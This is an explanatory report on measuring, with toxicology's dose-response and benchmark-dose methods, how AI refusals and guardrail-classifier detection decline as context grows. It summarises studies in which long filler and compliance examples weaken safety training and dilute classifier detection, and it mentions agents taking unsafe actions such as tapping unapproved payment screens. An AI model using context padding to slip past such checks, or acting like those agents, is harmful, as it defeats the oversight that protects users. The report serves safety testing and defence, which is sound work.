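# Measuring how AI safety behaviour changes as context accumulates, using dose-response methods

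## What it means to treat added context as a dose

Developers train chatbots such as ChatGPT to refuse many harmful requests, but that training can hold up less well in long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as the conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it may give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

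OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) has since reported improvements, with the company's latest models over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. That figure applies to the conversations tested and may not hold at twice the length, or with a long document in place of a long chat. To find out, a tester has to vary the amount of text in steps and record how often the model fails at each one. Toxicologists do the same with chemicals. They vary the dose, count the animals harmed and draw a curve through the results. Dose-response methods for language models would borrow that procedure, with added text as the dose and unsafe answers as the harm.

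### What a model reads and why it refuses

A language model handles text in tokens, small chunks that are often a word or part of a word. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) puts a token at about three-quarters of an English word, so 100,000 tokens are about 75,000 words, the length of a novel. The context is everything the model reads before it answers: the developer's instructions (the system prompt), documents, examples, earlier turns of the conversation and the request itself. The context window is the largest context a model can take in. Context windows grew from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to 2 million in Grok 4 Fast (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025, *When Refusals Fail*).

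Users type only a small part of the text that fills these context windows. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the context, so the model can use text that was not in its training data. Agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps, add each tool's output to the context as they go.

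Models also pick up patterns from what they read, an ability called in-context learning. If a model reads a few English words, each followed by its French translation, and then one more English word, it will usually supply the French. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, don't change. A compliance example is a question and answer, placed in the context, in which an assistant answers a harmful request. Through in-context learning, enough of these examples can lead a model to answer the next harmful request too.

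A model that has only learned to continue text has no settled habit of refusing, so developers train it to refuse at a later stage. They show it harmful requests paired with the answers they want, or score its answers and adjust its weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. The answer they want can be something other than a refusal. OpenAI, for example, trains GPT-5 to give a partial or high-level answer where a detailed one could be unsafe. It also trains its reasoning models to apply safety guidelines as they think, a method that *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* calls deliberative alignment. Many products add a guardrail classifier, a separate model that labels inputs or outputs safe or unsafe. All of these are learned tendencies, and their strength can depend on anything in the context.

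### Why a short test may not predict a long one

Refusal tests have mostly used short prompts. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a typical example, gave 56 models 440 unsafe requests, mostly with no system prompt, and recorded the share that each model fulfilled. In such a test, the request is almost all that the model reads. A 100-token request surrounded by 100,000 tokens of company reports makes up only about a thousandth of the context. This drop in the request's share of the context is called dilution, and it seems to matter a good deal, at least for guardrail classifiers. *LongGuard* (2026) found that these classifiers' detection of unsafe content fell by about 50 percentage points on average as inputs grew from 250 to 32,000 tokens. It attributed most of the loss to dilution and a smaller part to length itself.

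There are other possible causes. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that training may concentrate on short sequences, which would leave long tasks unfamiliar. Long inputs also reduce general ability. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models at lengths from 8,000 to 1 million tokens and found that most declined gradually up to 128,000 tokens, with sharp drops in some beyond that. A model that loses track of its input may forget an instruction to be careful. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports this problem in a model built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training them to remember better kept the model aligned for longer.

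The most direct evidence comes from Hadeliya and colleagues, who gave agents harmful tasks and then lengthened the context with filler, meaning harmless added text. With 200,000 tokens of random filler after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, or to about half its starting level according to the results section. In either case, a test using only short prompts would have ranked the two models correctly for short prompts but given little information about long ones. The rise in GPT-4.1-nano's refusals is not clearly an improvement in safety, since Hadeliya and colleagues think something other than safety training may have caused them.

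More context should sometimes make a model more careful, because a request that looks ordinary on its own can be alarming after earlier signs of distress. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to make that connection, and reports a 50% improvement in safe responses in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. Added text can therefore make responses safer or less safe, so its effect has to be measured for each model and kind of text.

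### The dose-response curve

Suppose a laboratory gives four groups of 50 rats daily doses of 0, 50, 100 and 200 units of a chemical. It later finds liver damage in 2, 3, 10 and 30 rats, or 4%, 6%, 20% and 60% of each group. Plotting these percentages against dose gives a dose-response curve. The 4% at zero dose is the background rate, the share of rats that develop liver damage without the chemical.

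Toxicologists first estimate the benchmark dose, which is the dose that produces a small effect chosen in advance. A common choice is an extra risk of 10%, which means that the chemical harms one in ten of the animals that would otherwise have stayed healthy. In the example, that means damage in 13.6% of the rats (the original 4% plus a tenth of the remaining 96%), and a curve through the data reaches that level somewhere between 50 and 100 units. Regulators usually divide the lower confidence limit of the benchmark dose by an uncertainty factor, typically 100, to allow for differences between species and between people, as *The methodology of quantitative risk assessment studies* explains.

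They also ask whether any dose has no effect at all. An older method looks for the highest tested dose with no statistically detectable effect, called the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), which is 50 units in the example. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012) warns against treating the NOAEL as a true threshold. If none of 50 animals falls ill, the true rate of illness could still be as high as 7%, and if only six animals were tested, it could be as high as 49%. In simulations and re-analyses of past studies, the estimated effect at the NOAEL averaged about 5–20% above the control group. Similarly, if a model gives no unsafe answers to 50 harmful requests, testers can't conclude that its true rate of unsafe answers is zero.

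The EPA prefers the benchmark dose for these reasons, but the Committee on Toxicity's *Benchmark Dose Modelling in a UK Chemical Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) recommends using it alongside the older method, partly because many existing studies have too few doses to support a fitted curve.

People are rarely exposed to one chemical at a time, and a model's context can likewise contain a long document, a long conversation and a set of compliance examples all at once. Toxicologists can use benchmark doses to compare the potency of different substances and to assess mixtures, because each benchmark dose corresponds to the same size of effect.

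### Matching the parts

Most parts of an animal study have a counterpart in a test of a language model.

| Chemical study | Model test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | Kind of text added | Unrelated filler, compliance examples, earlier turns |
| Dose | Amount of that text, in a stated unit | 50,000 tokens |
| Route of exposure | Position of the text in the context | Before or after the request |
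| Species or strain | Model, in a fixed version | GPT-4.1-nano |
| Individual animal | One run of one harmful request | One request, asked once at one dose |
| Response | Share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer | 12 of 100 |
| Background rate | Unsafe share at zero dose | 3 of 100 with nothing added |

The analogy with animal dose-response studies is weakest when it comes to the individual animal. Each rat in a study is a separate subject, but fifty answers can all come from one model and vary because the requests differ and the model picks its words partly at random. The curve therefore describes how one model responds to a particular set of requests, and a different set could give a different curve.

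Position has its own row because, in two of the models Hadeliya and colleagues tested, performance fell faster when filler came after the task description than when the same amount came before it.

### Where the analogy breaks

Unlike a rat that has received 200 units, a model can return to zero dose, because answering a question leaves its weights unchanged and a tester can clear the context. The tester can therefore make the same request at every dose, so that each request serves as its own control. With commercial products, the tester would have to exclude features that carry information between conversations. ChatGPT, for instance, can keep short safety notes from one conversation and use them in another.

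People's exposure to a chemical depends largely on their diet, work and surroundings, but someone trying to get past a model's safeguards can choose what kind of text to add and how much, and can try again after a failure. Average results under ordinary use may therefore be a poor guide to the worst case.

The third difference, which causes more trouble for the mathematics, is that a language model's response may fall as the dose rises. Benchmark-dose modelling generally assumes that the response "does not ordinarily decrease with higher doses", in the words of the EPA guidance. But when Hadeliya and colleagues extended the filler for GPT-4.1-nano from 200,000 to 800,000 tokens, its refusal rate came back down. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which measured how far a user's opinion sways a model's answers, treated the user's stated confidence as a dose. The effect peaked at the middle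 level of confidence in GPT-5 mini, fell with each increase in Claude Haiku 4.5, and rose clearly with both increases only in Claude Sonnet 5.

Failure First's *The U-Curve of AI Safety* reports a U-shaped curve from a small pilot. A model with 1.5 billion parameters complied with adversarial requests 80% of the time with no added context, 40% with 500 or 2,000 tokens of harmless text, and 80% with 15,000 tokens. Each point rests on five runs, so the shape could easily be chance. The largest dose also exceeded the model's 4,096-token window and pushed the safety instructions out of it, which is a different kind of failure from failing to follow instructions that are still in the window. Still, a curve that falls and then rises may start above the chosen level of harm or cross it more than once, and a single benchmark dose would then be misleading.

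### How much of this exists already

No published study appears to have computed a benchmark dose for a language model's refusals. The nearest precedent is Kaplanski's study of drift in generated text, which did not measure refusals. Kaplanski repeatedly fed a model its own output, inserted between 5 and 400 tokens of text, and checked whether the run ended differently from a matching run without the insertion. About 40 tokens were enough to change the ending in half the runs, a figure modelled on the half-effect dose in pharmacology. But two runs with no insertion already ended differently about 35% of the time, which shows why a dose-response study needs a zero-dose group. The largest effect above that background was about 32 percentage points.

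*No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) measured unsafe output from image generators, treating the unsafe share of the training images as the dose. As that share rose from 0% to 9.6%, unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 26.4% and levelled off. A Hill curve, a standard shape in pharmacology, fitted the results well. The same 96,000 unsafe images raised unsafe output more in a training set of 1 million than in one of 8 million, so the effect depended on the proportion of unsafe images rather than their number. Whether the same holds for context is an open question that anyone choosing a unit of dose will have to address.

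*Alignment Backfire* (2026) looked for a threshold in groups of interacting language models, where the dose was the proportion of alignment and the response was a harmful side effect of it. A line with a bend at the median fitted the data no better than a straight line, so the paper concludes that there is no safe dose. The test does not support so broad a conclusion, because testing for a bend at the median cannot show what happens at very low doses.

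*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that the field overlooks decades of established practice in measuring risk. It recommended adopting some of that practice, including estimates that combine how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A benchmark dose for refusal would be another method borrowed from risk measurement. So far it is only a proposal, which would combine toxicology's curves and confidence limits with the failure rates that research on long contexts has begun to report at a range of doses.

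## Choosing how to measure the dose

Toxicologists often state a dose relative to body weight, because an amount that kills a mouse may do nothing to a horse. A tester measuring added context can likewise use an absolute dose, such as the number of tokens, examples, documents or turns, or a relative one, such as the share of the input that is safety-relevant. Two tests with the same dose in one unit can have very different doses in another.

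### Why the units come apart

A context of 32,000 tokens can hold 10 compliance examples of 3,200 tokens each, or 500 examples of 64 tokens. The two doses are equal if the tester counts tokens, but the second is 50 times larger if the tester counts examples. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) filled 128,000 tokens with 128, 512 or 2,048 examples.

Counting documents or turns has the same problem. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) used retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs as the dose and found that even one could change how safely a model behaved, but each extra paragraph also made the input longer. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) found that in long conversations, violations of formatting rules correlated with the number of tokens but barely with the number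 of turns.

To isolate the effect of the number of documents, a tester has to vary it while keeping the total length the same. *More Documents, Same Length* (Levy, Mazor and colleagues, 2025) did this for question answering. Each question came with 20 Wikipedia paragraphs, of which only two to four helped to answer it. Levy and colleagues removed some of the unhelpful paragraphs and lengthened the others with text from the same articles, which kept the total length the same and the useful paragraphs in similar positions. Most of the six models scored 5–10% better with fewer documents, though the two Qwen2 models hardly changed. When the unhelpful paragraphs were chosen at random, the larger models did better with more documents, so the effect of adding a document depended on its content even at a fixed length.

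### Tokens vary between models

Any input can be measured in tokens, but the same text can give different counts in different model families because each family splits text in its own way. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) compared ten tokenizers, the programs that do the splitting, on eight kinds of text. Characters per token differed between tokenizers by about 20–50% for most kinds of text, and by 100% for emoji and strings of digits. The word "antidisestablishmentarianism" was split into four to nine tokens, depending on the tokenizer.

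The common rule that a token is about three-quarters of a word is also rough. Roberts and colleagues found well over 0.75 words per token for common words with Claude and Gemini. For words drawn at random from a large English dictionary, the average was only 0.35–0.45.

The token count for the same text can also change between versions of one model. Anthropic says its Claude Opus 4.7 can use up to 1.35 times as many tokens as Opus 4.6 for the same input. At that ratio, a tester who gave each model 100,000 tokens would be giving Opus 4.7 about a quarter less text, and it might look safer for that reason alone. Roberts and colleagues suggest comparing models in characters, or in the tokens of one reference tokenizer. The model's own count is still worth recording because it shows how full the context window is.

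### Spacing the doses and placing the text

Doses of context usually work best when each is a fixed multiple of the one before, which spaces them evenly on a logarithmic scale. *LongGuard*, the study of guardrail classifiers, doubled its input length seven times, from 256 words to 32,768. Eight equal steps up to the same maximum would have put the shortest input at 4,096 words. By that length, one classifier's detection rate for unsafe samples (WildGuard's) had already fallen from 86% to 14%, so a test with equal steps would have missed that decline.

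A logarithmic scale has no zero, so the tester has to include a separate group with no added text. LongGuard's main test has no such group, since even its 256-word inputs contain filler. The doses at the top of the scale are also far apart. Hadeliya and colleagues saw Grok 4 Fast's performance on agent tasks collapse between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, which is a single doubling. A second round of tests can add doses wherever the first round shows a sudden change.

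The position of the unsafe passage also matters, and its effect can grow with prompt length. LongGuard put unsafe passages at the start, the end and three points in between. In 256-word prompts, the classifiers' detection rate was 6.7 percentage points higher for passages at the two ends than for those in the middle. The gap was 30.9 points at 16,384 words. It narrowed again at 32,768 words, partly because detection at the very end of the prompt dropped from 55% to 31%. If position varies from dose to dose, a tester could mistake its effect for an effect of length, so every dose needs the same position or the same mix of positions.

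### Separating dilution from length

Suppose a tester adds filler around a 128-word unsafe passage. At a total of 256 words the passage makes up half the input, and at 32,768 words it makes up 0.4%. The input has become 128 times longer and the passage's share of it 128 times smaller, so if detection falls, either change could be the cause. LongGuard calls the passage a needle, after the needle in a haystack, and defines the needle share as

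s = passage length / total length

where both lengths are in words.

LongGuard separates the two doses by running two arms, or versions of the test. The Benign-Fill arm surrounds each unsafe passage with neutral text from Wikipedia, so the input gets longer and the needle share falls. The Needle-Repeat arm repeats the passage until the input reaches the same total length, which keeps the share at 100%. The passages came from 17 public safety benchmarks.

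| Arm | Length | Needle share | Detected at 256 words | Detected at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign-Fill | Rises | Falls | 76.0% | 25.1% |
| Needle-Repeat | Rises | Stays at 100% | 85.4% | 67.5% |

Detection fell by 50.9 points with filler and by 17.9 points with repetition. If the drop with repetition is due to length alone, dilution accounts for the other 33 points lost with filler, or about two-thirds of that loss.

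That split is only approximate, because repeating a passage changes more than the length. It also adds unsafe text, which gives the classifier more chances to detect it, so the arm may understate how much length impairs detection. But a passage repeated hundreds of times is an unusual input, which could make the classifier fail for reasons other than length.

The needle share is the amount of unsafe text divided by the total length, so an experiment can hold one of these three quantities constant but can never change just one. Benign-Fill holds the amount of unsafe text constant, and Needle-Repeat holds the share constant. A third arm could hold the length at 32,768 words and replace more and more of the filler with copies of the unsafe passage. If dilution is the main cause, detection should recover as the number of copies increases.

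LongGuard also reports detection by needle share, the fraction of the input that the unsafe passage takes up. When the share was at least half, classifiers detected 73.7% of unsafe prompts and 83.5% of unsafe responses. When it was below 0.5%, they detected 31.7% and 33.6%. The lowest shares come mostly from the longest inputs, so these results don't separate the effect of share from the effect of length. A better comparison would use inputs with the same share but different lengths, such as a 10-word passage in 1,000 words and a 320-word passage in 32,000.

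Needle share also cannot be measured when no single passage contains the harm. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested models on such cases, with harmful aims spread in fragments across contexts of up to 64,000 tokens.

Detection fell by very different amounts across the classifiers in LongGuard's averages. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's fell only from 84% to 69%, while WildGuard's fell from 86% to almost zero. LongGuard reports testing 15 guardrails, but its 15 rows of results cover 13 models, two of which appear in both a strict and a loose setting. The reported averages of 76.0% and 25.1% match the averages for the 13 models with those two set to strict. Across all 15 rows, average detection fell from 73.1% to 23.0%, nearly the same drop.

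Detection sometimes rises slightly with length in LongGuard's results, although the paper also describes the decline as monotonic, meaning that detection never rises as length increases. NemotronGuardV2 detected 17.1% of unsafe samples at 4,096 words, 21.7% at 16,384 and 25.1% at 32,768. Detection by NemotronGuardV3 and LlamaGuard4 also rose slightly between the last two lengths. A curve fitted to one of these classifiers should therefore allow for increases.

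Some of the misses were outputs that LongGuard's software could not read, which LongGuard counted as errors. At 32,768 words, these made up about 40% of WildGuard's outputs and 36% of NemotronGuardV3's. A product could treat an unreadable output as a warning and block the input, which would make these classifiers look safer but also block more harmless text.

### What happens inside the classifier

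Language models combine information from different parts of a text through attention. When a model processes a token, it gives a weight to every token it can draw on, and the weights add up to 1. Filler can therefore take weight away from an unsafe passage. LongGuard looked for this effect in six classifiers by measuring the weights at the last token before each verdict.

As the amount of Benign-Fill rose from 256 to 32,768 words, the classifiers' attention to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of three to five. A fixed-length passage's share of the text fell far more, by a factor of 128, so the classifiers still distinguished the passage from the filler, but less strongly.

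LongGuard then measured logits, the scores that a model gives to each possible next token. It subtracted the score for "safe" from the score for "unsafe":

margin = logit(unsafe) − logit(safe)

A classifier returns "unsafe" when the margin is positive. As filler increased, the average margin shrank in all six classifiers. In several, the margin fell below zero for many unsafe samples, which changed their verdict to "safe". In the Needle-Repeat arm, attention on the unsafe text rose with length and the margins did not shrink consistently. LongGuard suggests that the loss of detection in that arm comes from other effects of length, such as reaching the limits of the context window.

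Attention, margin and detection also moved together across the 48 combinations of classifier and length. After controlling for length, LongGuard found a correlation of 0.65 between attention and margin and 0.83 between margin and detection. These correlations fit the dilution account but, as LongGuard acknowledges, can't prove it, because another factor could cause all three to change.

The stronger evidence comes from changing what the classifier can see. LongGuard took inputs of 8,192 words or more and hid the filler, so that the six classifiers could attend only to the unsafe passage and their own instructions. Detection rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When LongGuard instead hid the passage and left an equal amount of filler visible, detection fell to 24.0%. Shortening the visible text therefore helped only when the unsafe passage stayed visible.

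Classifiers labelled 24.0% of these inputs unsafe even when the unsafe passage was hidden. Some of their correct detections in the full inputs may therefore not have depended on that passage.

LongGuard also intervened on attention heads, the parts of each layer that compute separate sets of attention weights. It chose the 5% of heads that most consistently gave more attention to the unsafe passage than to the filler. Multiplying their attention to the passage by 2, 4 and 8 raised detection by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points, respectively. The same change to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. Attention to the passage seems to affect the verdict, but the gains are small compared with a loss of 50 points.

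### Checking the text in pieces

If dilution is the main problem, splitting the input should help, because an unsafe passage then makes up a large share of the piece that contains it. Chunked detection cuts a long text into pieces of 64 to 512 words, runs the classifier on each piece, and labels the whole text unsafe if the classifier flags any piece.

LongGuard scored this method with F1, a measure out of 100 that combines the share of unsafe texts detected with the share of alarms that are correct. For texts of 32,768 words, splitting the text into 256-word pieces raised the six classifiers' average F1 from 40.2 to 78.1.

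The cost is more false alarms, because every piece is another chance to make one. If each piece has a probability q of setting off a false alarm, and the pieces are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm among N pieces is

1 − (1 − q)^N

Even if q is only 0.2%, a text cut into 512 pieces would have a 64% chance of a false alarm. In LongGuard's test on safe texts of 32,768 words, using 64-word pieces produced false alarms on 75% of the texts, and using 512-word pieces produced them on 35%. False alarms could be more common on ordinary documents, because LongGuard had removed any filler that a group of the classifiers it tested labelled unsafe.

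LongGuard's recommended version splits text into chunks whose size depends on the text's length and whether it is a prompt or a response. Averaged over all lengths, it raised F1 from 64.9 to 82.0, but false alarms also rose from 17% to 29%. At the longest length, it processed about three times as much text. Another method, which uses less computation, strengthens the attention heads described above without needing the location of the unsafe passage. It raised F1 to 76.4 with false alarms at 22%, but it requires access to the model's internals. Chunked detection works without that access, though it could miss a harmful aim spread over several chunks that each look harmless.

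### Whether length does harm by itself

LongGuard's Needle-Repeat arm suggests that length has some effect even without dilution, but other studies disagree about its size. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) inserted up to 30,000 tokens between the facts of a problem and the question about them. Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

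Du and colleagues then tried to remove the distraction by replacing the inserted essays with blank space, but accuracy was still lower. It was also lower when they masked the inserted tokens, which stops the model from attending to them but keeps the distance they create. With 30,000 masked tokens, both models they tested lost at least 7.9 points on every task, so Du and colleagues concluded that length alone lowers accuracy.

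Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that blank space and masking are poor ways to test length. When a small model had to find a fact, masked filler lowered its accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while the same filler left visible did not lower it. Masking leaves position gaps that don't occur in training, which may cause the failure. On multiple-choice questions, about 4,000 tokens of blank space cut the same model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, whereas ordinary neutral text cut it only to 57.5%.

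LongGuard also masked its filler, so Liu's objection applies to it too. The six classifiers detected about 79% of unsafe samples at 256 words but only 70.2% in long inputs with the filler masked. The remaining gap could come from length or from the masking.

Liu's results may not apply to safety behaviour, because they come mostly from fact-finding tasks with models of up to 3 billion parameters. In Du and colleagues' experiments, visible essays did reduce accuracy on reasoning tasks, and judging whether to refuse a request may have more in common with reasoning than with finding a fact. But Liu's results are still a good reason to use ordinary, visible text as the main length control and to use blank space or masking only in addition to it.

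### A procedure for choosing the unit

The unit should match the decision the test is meant to inform. A company choosing a maximum length for uploaded documents needs to measure the dose in characters or tokens, because it can set a limit in those units. A researcher studying how models copy patterns needs to count examples. Needle share, the fraction of the text that is unsafe, suits tests of a guardrail classifier that searches for an unsafe passage.

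Needle share is less clearly suited to models that have to refuse harmful requests. LongGuard tested only classifiers, whose task is to find unsafe text. A chatbot usually receives the harmful request as a direct question, often at the end of the context, and may detect it easily but answer anyway. The share of the context taken up by the request, or by the developer's safety instructions, could still matter, but a tester would have to show that it does.

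Each unit then needs a control arm that changes the dose in that unit while holding its closest rival constant, or the reverse.

| Unit of dose | What usually changes with it | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens or characters | Share taken up by the safety-relevant text | Repeat that text so that its share stays constant |
| Examples | Total length | Fit different numbers of examples into the same length |
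| Documents | Total length | Use fewer, longer documents with the same total length |
| Turns | Total length | Put the same amount of text into fewer turns |
| Needle share | Total length or amount of unsafe text | Test the same share at several lengths |

A control arm with neutral text of the same length is useful for every unit except needle share, where filler is already part of the dose. It shows whether compliance examples, for instance, do more harm than the same amount of neutral text. All arms should use the same requests, positions and model version.

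Whatever the main unit, the tester should also record the dose in the other units for every run, which takes almost no extra work. The results can then help the tester choose between units. If short and long examples give separate curves when plotted against tokens but fall on one curve when plotted against the number of examples, the number of examples is the better unit for that model. If the curves stay separate in both plots, one number is not enough to describe the dose, and the tester should report a separate curve for each length of example.

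Each control arm adds many conditions. Eight doses, three arms and five positions make 120 conditions, each with its own set of requests. A tester with a small budget could fix the position and run the control arms at only two doses, one in the middle of the range and one at the top. The middle dose is useful because a response that rises and then falls could look like no effect at the top dose.

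## Choosing how to measure the loss of safety

As the dose of context rises, a model may refuse less often, give more harmful answers, or complete more of a harmful task. These changes don't always occur together. A model that has lost track of a long input may stop refusing but also stop doing anything harmful, because it can no longer do the task. The measure chosen as the response therefore affects whether a curve shows safety getting worse or better.

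### Four possible measures

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Whether the model declines | Why it declined, and whether its other answers do any harm |
| Judged harmfulness | Harmful content in the answer | Failures too rare to appear in the sample |
| Completion of a harmful task | Harm that an agent actually carries out | Willing attempts that fail for lack of skill |
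| Log-probability of a harmful answer | Small changes in the likelihood of one answer | Harmful answers in other words |

Refusals are the easiest safety behaviour to count. A program can search for stock apologies, or a classifier can label each answer. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared both methods with human labels on answers to 450 prompts, some unsafe and some that only looked unsafe. The WildGuard classifier agreed with the human consensus on 96.3% of answers, and phrase matching on 90.0%.

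A model given many documents may refuse a request because it is harmful or because the model can't find the answer in them. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a test of models that answer from retrieved documents, used a second model to sort 4,065 refusals into safety refusals, complaints of insufficient information, and others. Measuring safety by the refusal rate alone would count all three as safe behaviour.

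Testers usually measure harmfulness by having another language model, called a judge, read the request and the answer and give a score. They count answers above a chosen cut-off as unsafe, but they differ on what makes an answer harmful. The human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) marked an answer as harmful if the model showed it was willing to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not have worked. The judge in RAG-Safety-Bench instead checks whether the answer contains specific content from a reference answer. If long contexts make a model's answers vaguer, safety could appear to improve under the second definition but not the first.

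For agents, the tester can check what the model did. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) gives agents 110 harmful tasks, such as frauds that involve finding a supplier and sending an email, and simulated tools to carry them out. Each task needs two to eight tools. The harm score runs from 0 to 1 and comes mostly from handwritten checks, such as whether the agent used the right tools in the right order, with partial credit for partial success. Andriushchenko and colleagues deliberately included skill in the score, because an attack that gets past a model's refusals but leaves it incoherent is less dangerous. The drawback is that a low score can reflect either refusal or incompetence.

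### Changes too small for sampling to show

All three measures depend on sampled answers. Suppose the probability of an unsafe answer to some request is one in a million with no added text and one in 10,000 after 50,000 added tokens. The risk has grown a hundredfold, but a tester who samples 100 answers at each dose will almost certainly see no unsafe ones.

The underlying probability can still be measured. As Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out, a single output either shows a behaviour or doesn't, but the probability that a request produces it is continuous. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a tester can take a harmful answer written in advance and add up the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities:

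log P(answer | context) = Σ log P(token | context, earlier tokens of the answer)

Computing a response's log-probability takes one pass through the model and no sampling. In base-10 logarithms, a rise in probability from one in a million to one in 10,000 is a change from −6 to −4, which is easy to see on a graph. Because of this sensitivity, research on repeated compliance examples has fitted its scaling laws to log-probabilities.

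The weakness of this measure is that it covers only one wording. If each token of a 50-token answer has a probability of one half, the whole answer has a probability of about one in 10¹⁵, even if the model would readily give the same information in other words. Added text can also raise the probability of a wording just by resembling its style. Jones and colleagues note that repeated sampling comes closer to measuring what testers want to know, but it takes a lot of compute.

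In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how much a small sample can miss. They gave five models 313 harmful requests with no added text. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most likely token at every step, a judge found harmful answers to 1.6% of requests. When it answered each one 10,000 times with random sampling, 74.0% of requests received at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

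Some of that increase could come from the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly flags an average of one safe answer in 10,000, and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 safe answers. Measuring rare failures therefore requires a more accurate judge as well as a larger sample.

Log-probabilities are best used alongside the rate of unsafe answers. A benchmark dose for a 10% extra risk has to be calculated from that rate, and a change in the log-probability of one answer doesn't convert into it. But log-probabilities can show that a model is getting closer to giving unsafe answers, even at doses where none of the sampled answers are unsafe.

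### The AgentHarm padding experiment

Hadeliya and colleagues used AgentHarm to measure both refusals and task completion. They chose the easiest version of its 44 public test tasks, which includes detailed instructions and a hint about which tool to use first. All four models could do these tasks without added text, so failures with added text were more likely to come from the context than from the tasks' difficulty.

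They added as many as 200,000 tokens of four kinds of filler, which they call padding: random tokens, passages of fiction, Wikipedia and textbook passages related to the type of harm, and descriptions of other tasks that the agent was told to ignore. They put the padding either between the system prompt and the task or after the task. The main results below are for random tokens placed after the task.

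| Model | Context window | Refusals of harmful tasks | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Benign score fell from 80% to 40%; harm score fell to a third |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fell from about 80% to about 10% or 40% | Benign score fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Fell slightly, then jumped near the window's limit | Benign score fell by 10 points |
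| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stayed very high | Harm score low throughout; benign tasks tested only up to 10,000 tokens |

The paper gives two conflicting figures for Grok 4 Fast's refusals, but neither would show that the model had become more dangerous, because at 200,000 tokens it could not complete even the benign tasks. The problem with the DeepSeek-V3.1 result is that the paper reports it at 200,000 tokens, which is more than the context window it lists for the model.

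GPT-4.1-nano shows the opposite pattern. As the context grew, it refused more often and its harm score fell. Its score on benign tasks halved over the same range, so at least part of the fall in harm came from a loss of ability rather than greater caution, which refusals and harm scores alone would not show. At 800,000 tokens, its refusals came back down, but its performance was worse still, and it did about equally badly on harmful and benign tasks.

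The kind of filler also affected scores. On harmful tasks, GPT-4.1-nano scored highest when the filler was fiction, followed by related articles, random tokens and descriptions of other tasks. Grok 4 Fast showed no such order, and its scores for all four kinds converged between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens.

With only 44 tasks, a refusal rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The rise in GPT-4.1-nano's refusals is much larger than that, but small differences between kinds of filler could be due to chance. Hadeliya and colleagues used GPT-4.1-nano to judge refusals for three of the models, including itself. For GPT-5 they switched to GPT-4o with a stricter prompt, because the smaller judge missed refusals in which GPT-5 offered a harmless alternative. Comparisons between GPT-5 and the other models are therefore less certain than comparisons between doses of the same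 model.

### When inability looks like safety

A low rate of harm is weak evidence of safety if the model couldn't have done the harm. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, tested this with agents that operate phones. They collected 700 moments at which the next tap could be harmful, such as when the agent reached a payment screen the user had not approved, and classified each agent's action as safe, unsafe or of no use either way.

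Measured by how often they took an unsafe action, AutoGLM 9B (9.5%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (10.4%) are about equally safe, but Gemini 3.1 Pro took the safe action in 62.0% of cases and AutoGLM 9B in only 19.0%. In the remaining 71.5%, AutoGLM 9B took a useless action. Useless actions also became more common when Tang and colleagues removed the image of the screen, which suggests that these actions reflect a lack of ability more than caution.

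Harmlessness that comes from incapability can disappear when a model improves. *SABER* (2026), a test of coding agents, found that DeepSeek-V3.2 failed through incapability less often than DeepSeek-V3 (13.8% against 26.1%) but had a higher rate of harmful outcomes (79.6% against 72.4%). The same could happen in long contexts if a developer improved a model's ability to use long inputs without also extending its safety training.

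The remedy is to run matched benign tasks at every dose. AgentHarm has a benign version of each harmful task, on the same topic but without the harmful aim. If an agent refuses the harmful version and completes the benign one, it probably refused because of the harm. If it refuses both, something else may be causing the refusals. If it fails at both without refusing, it has probably lost the ability to do the task. The match is never exact, since changing the aim also changes some of the details, but the benign score shows roughly how much harm would fall from lost ability alone.

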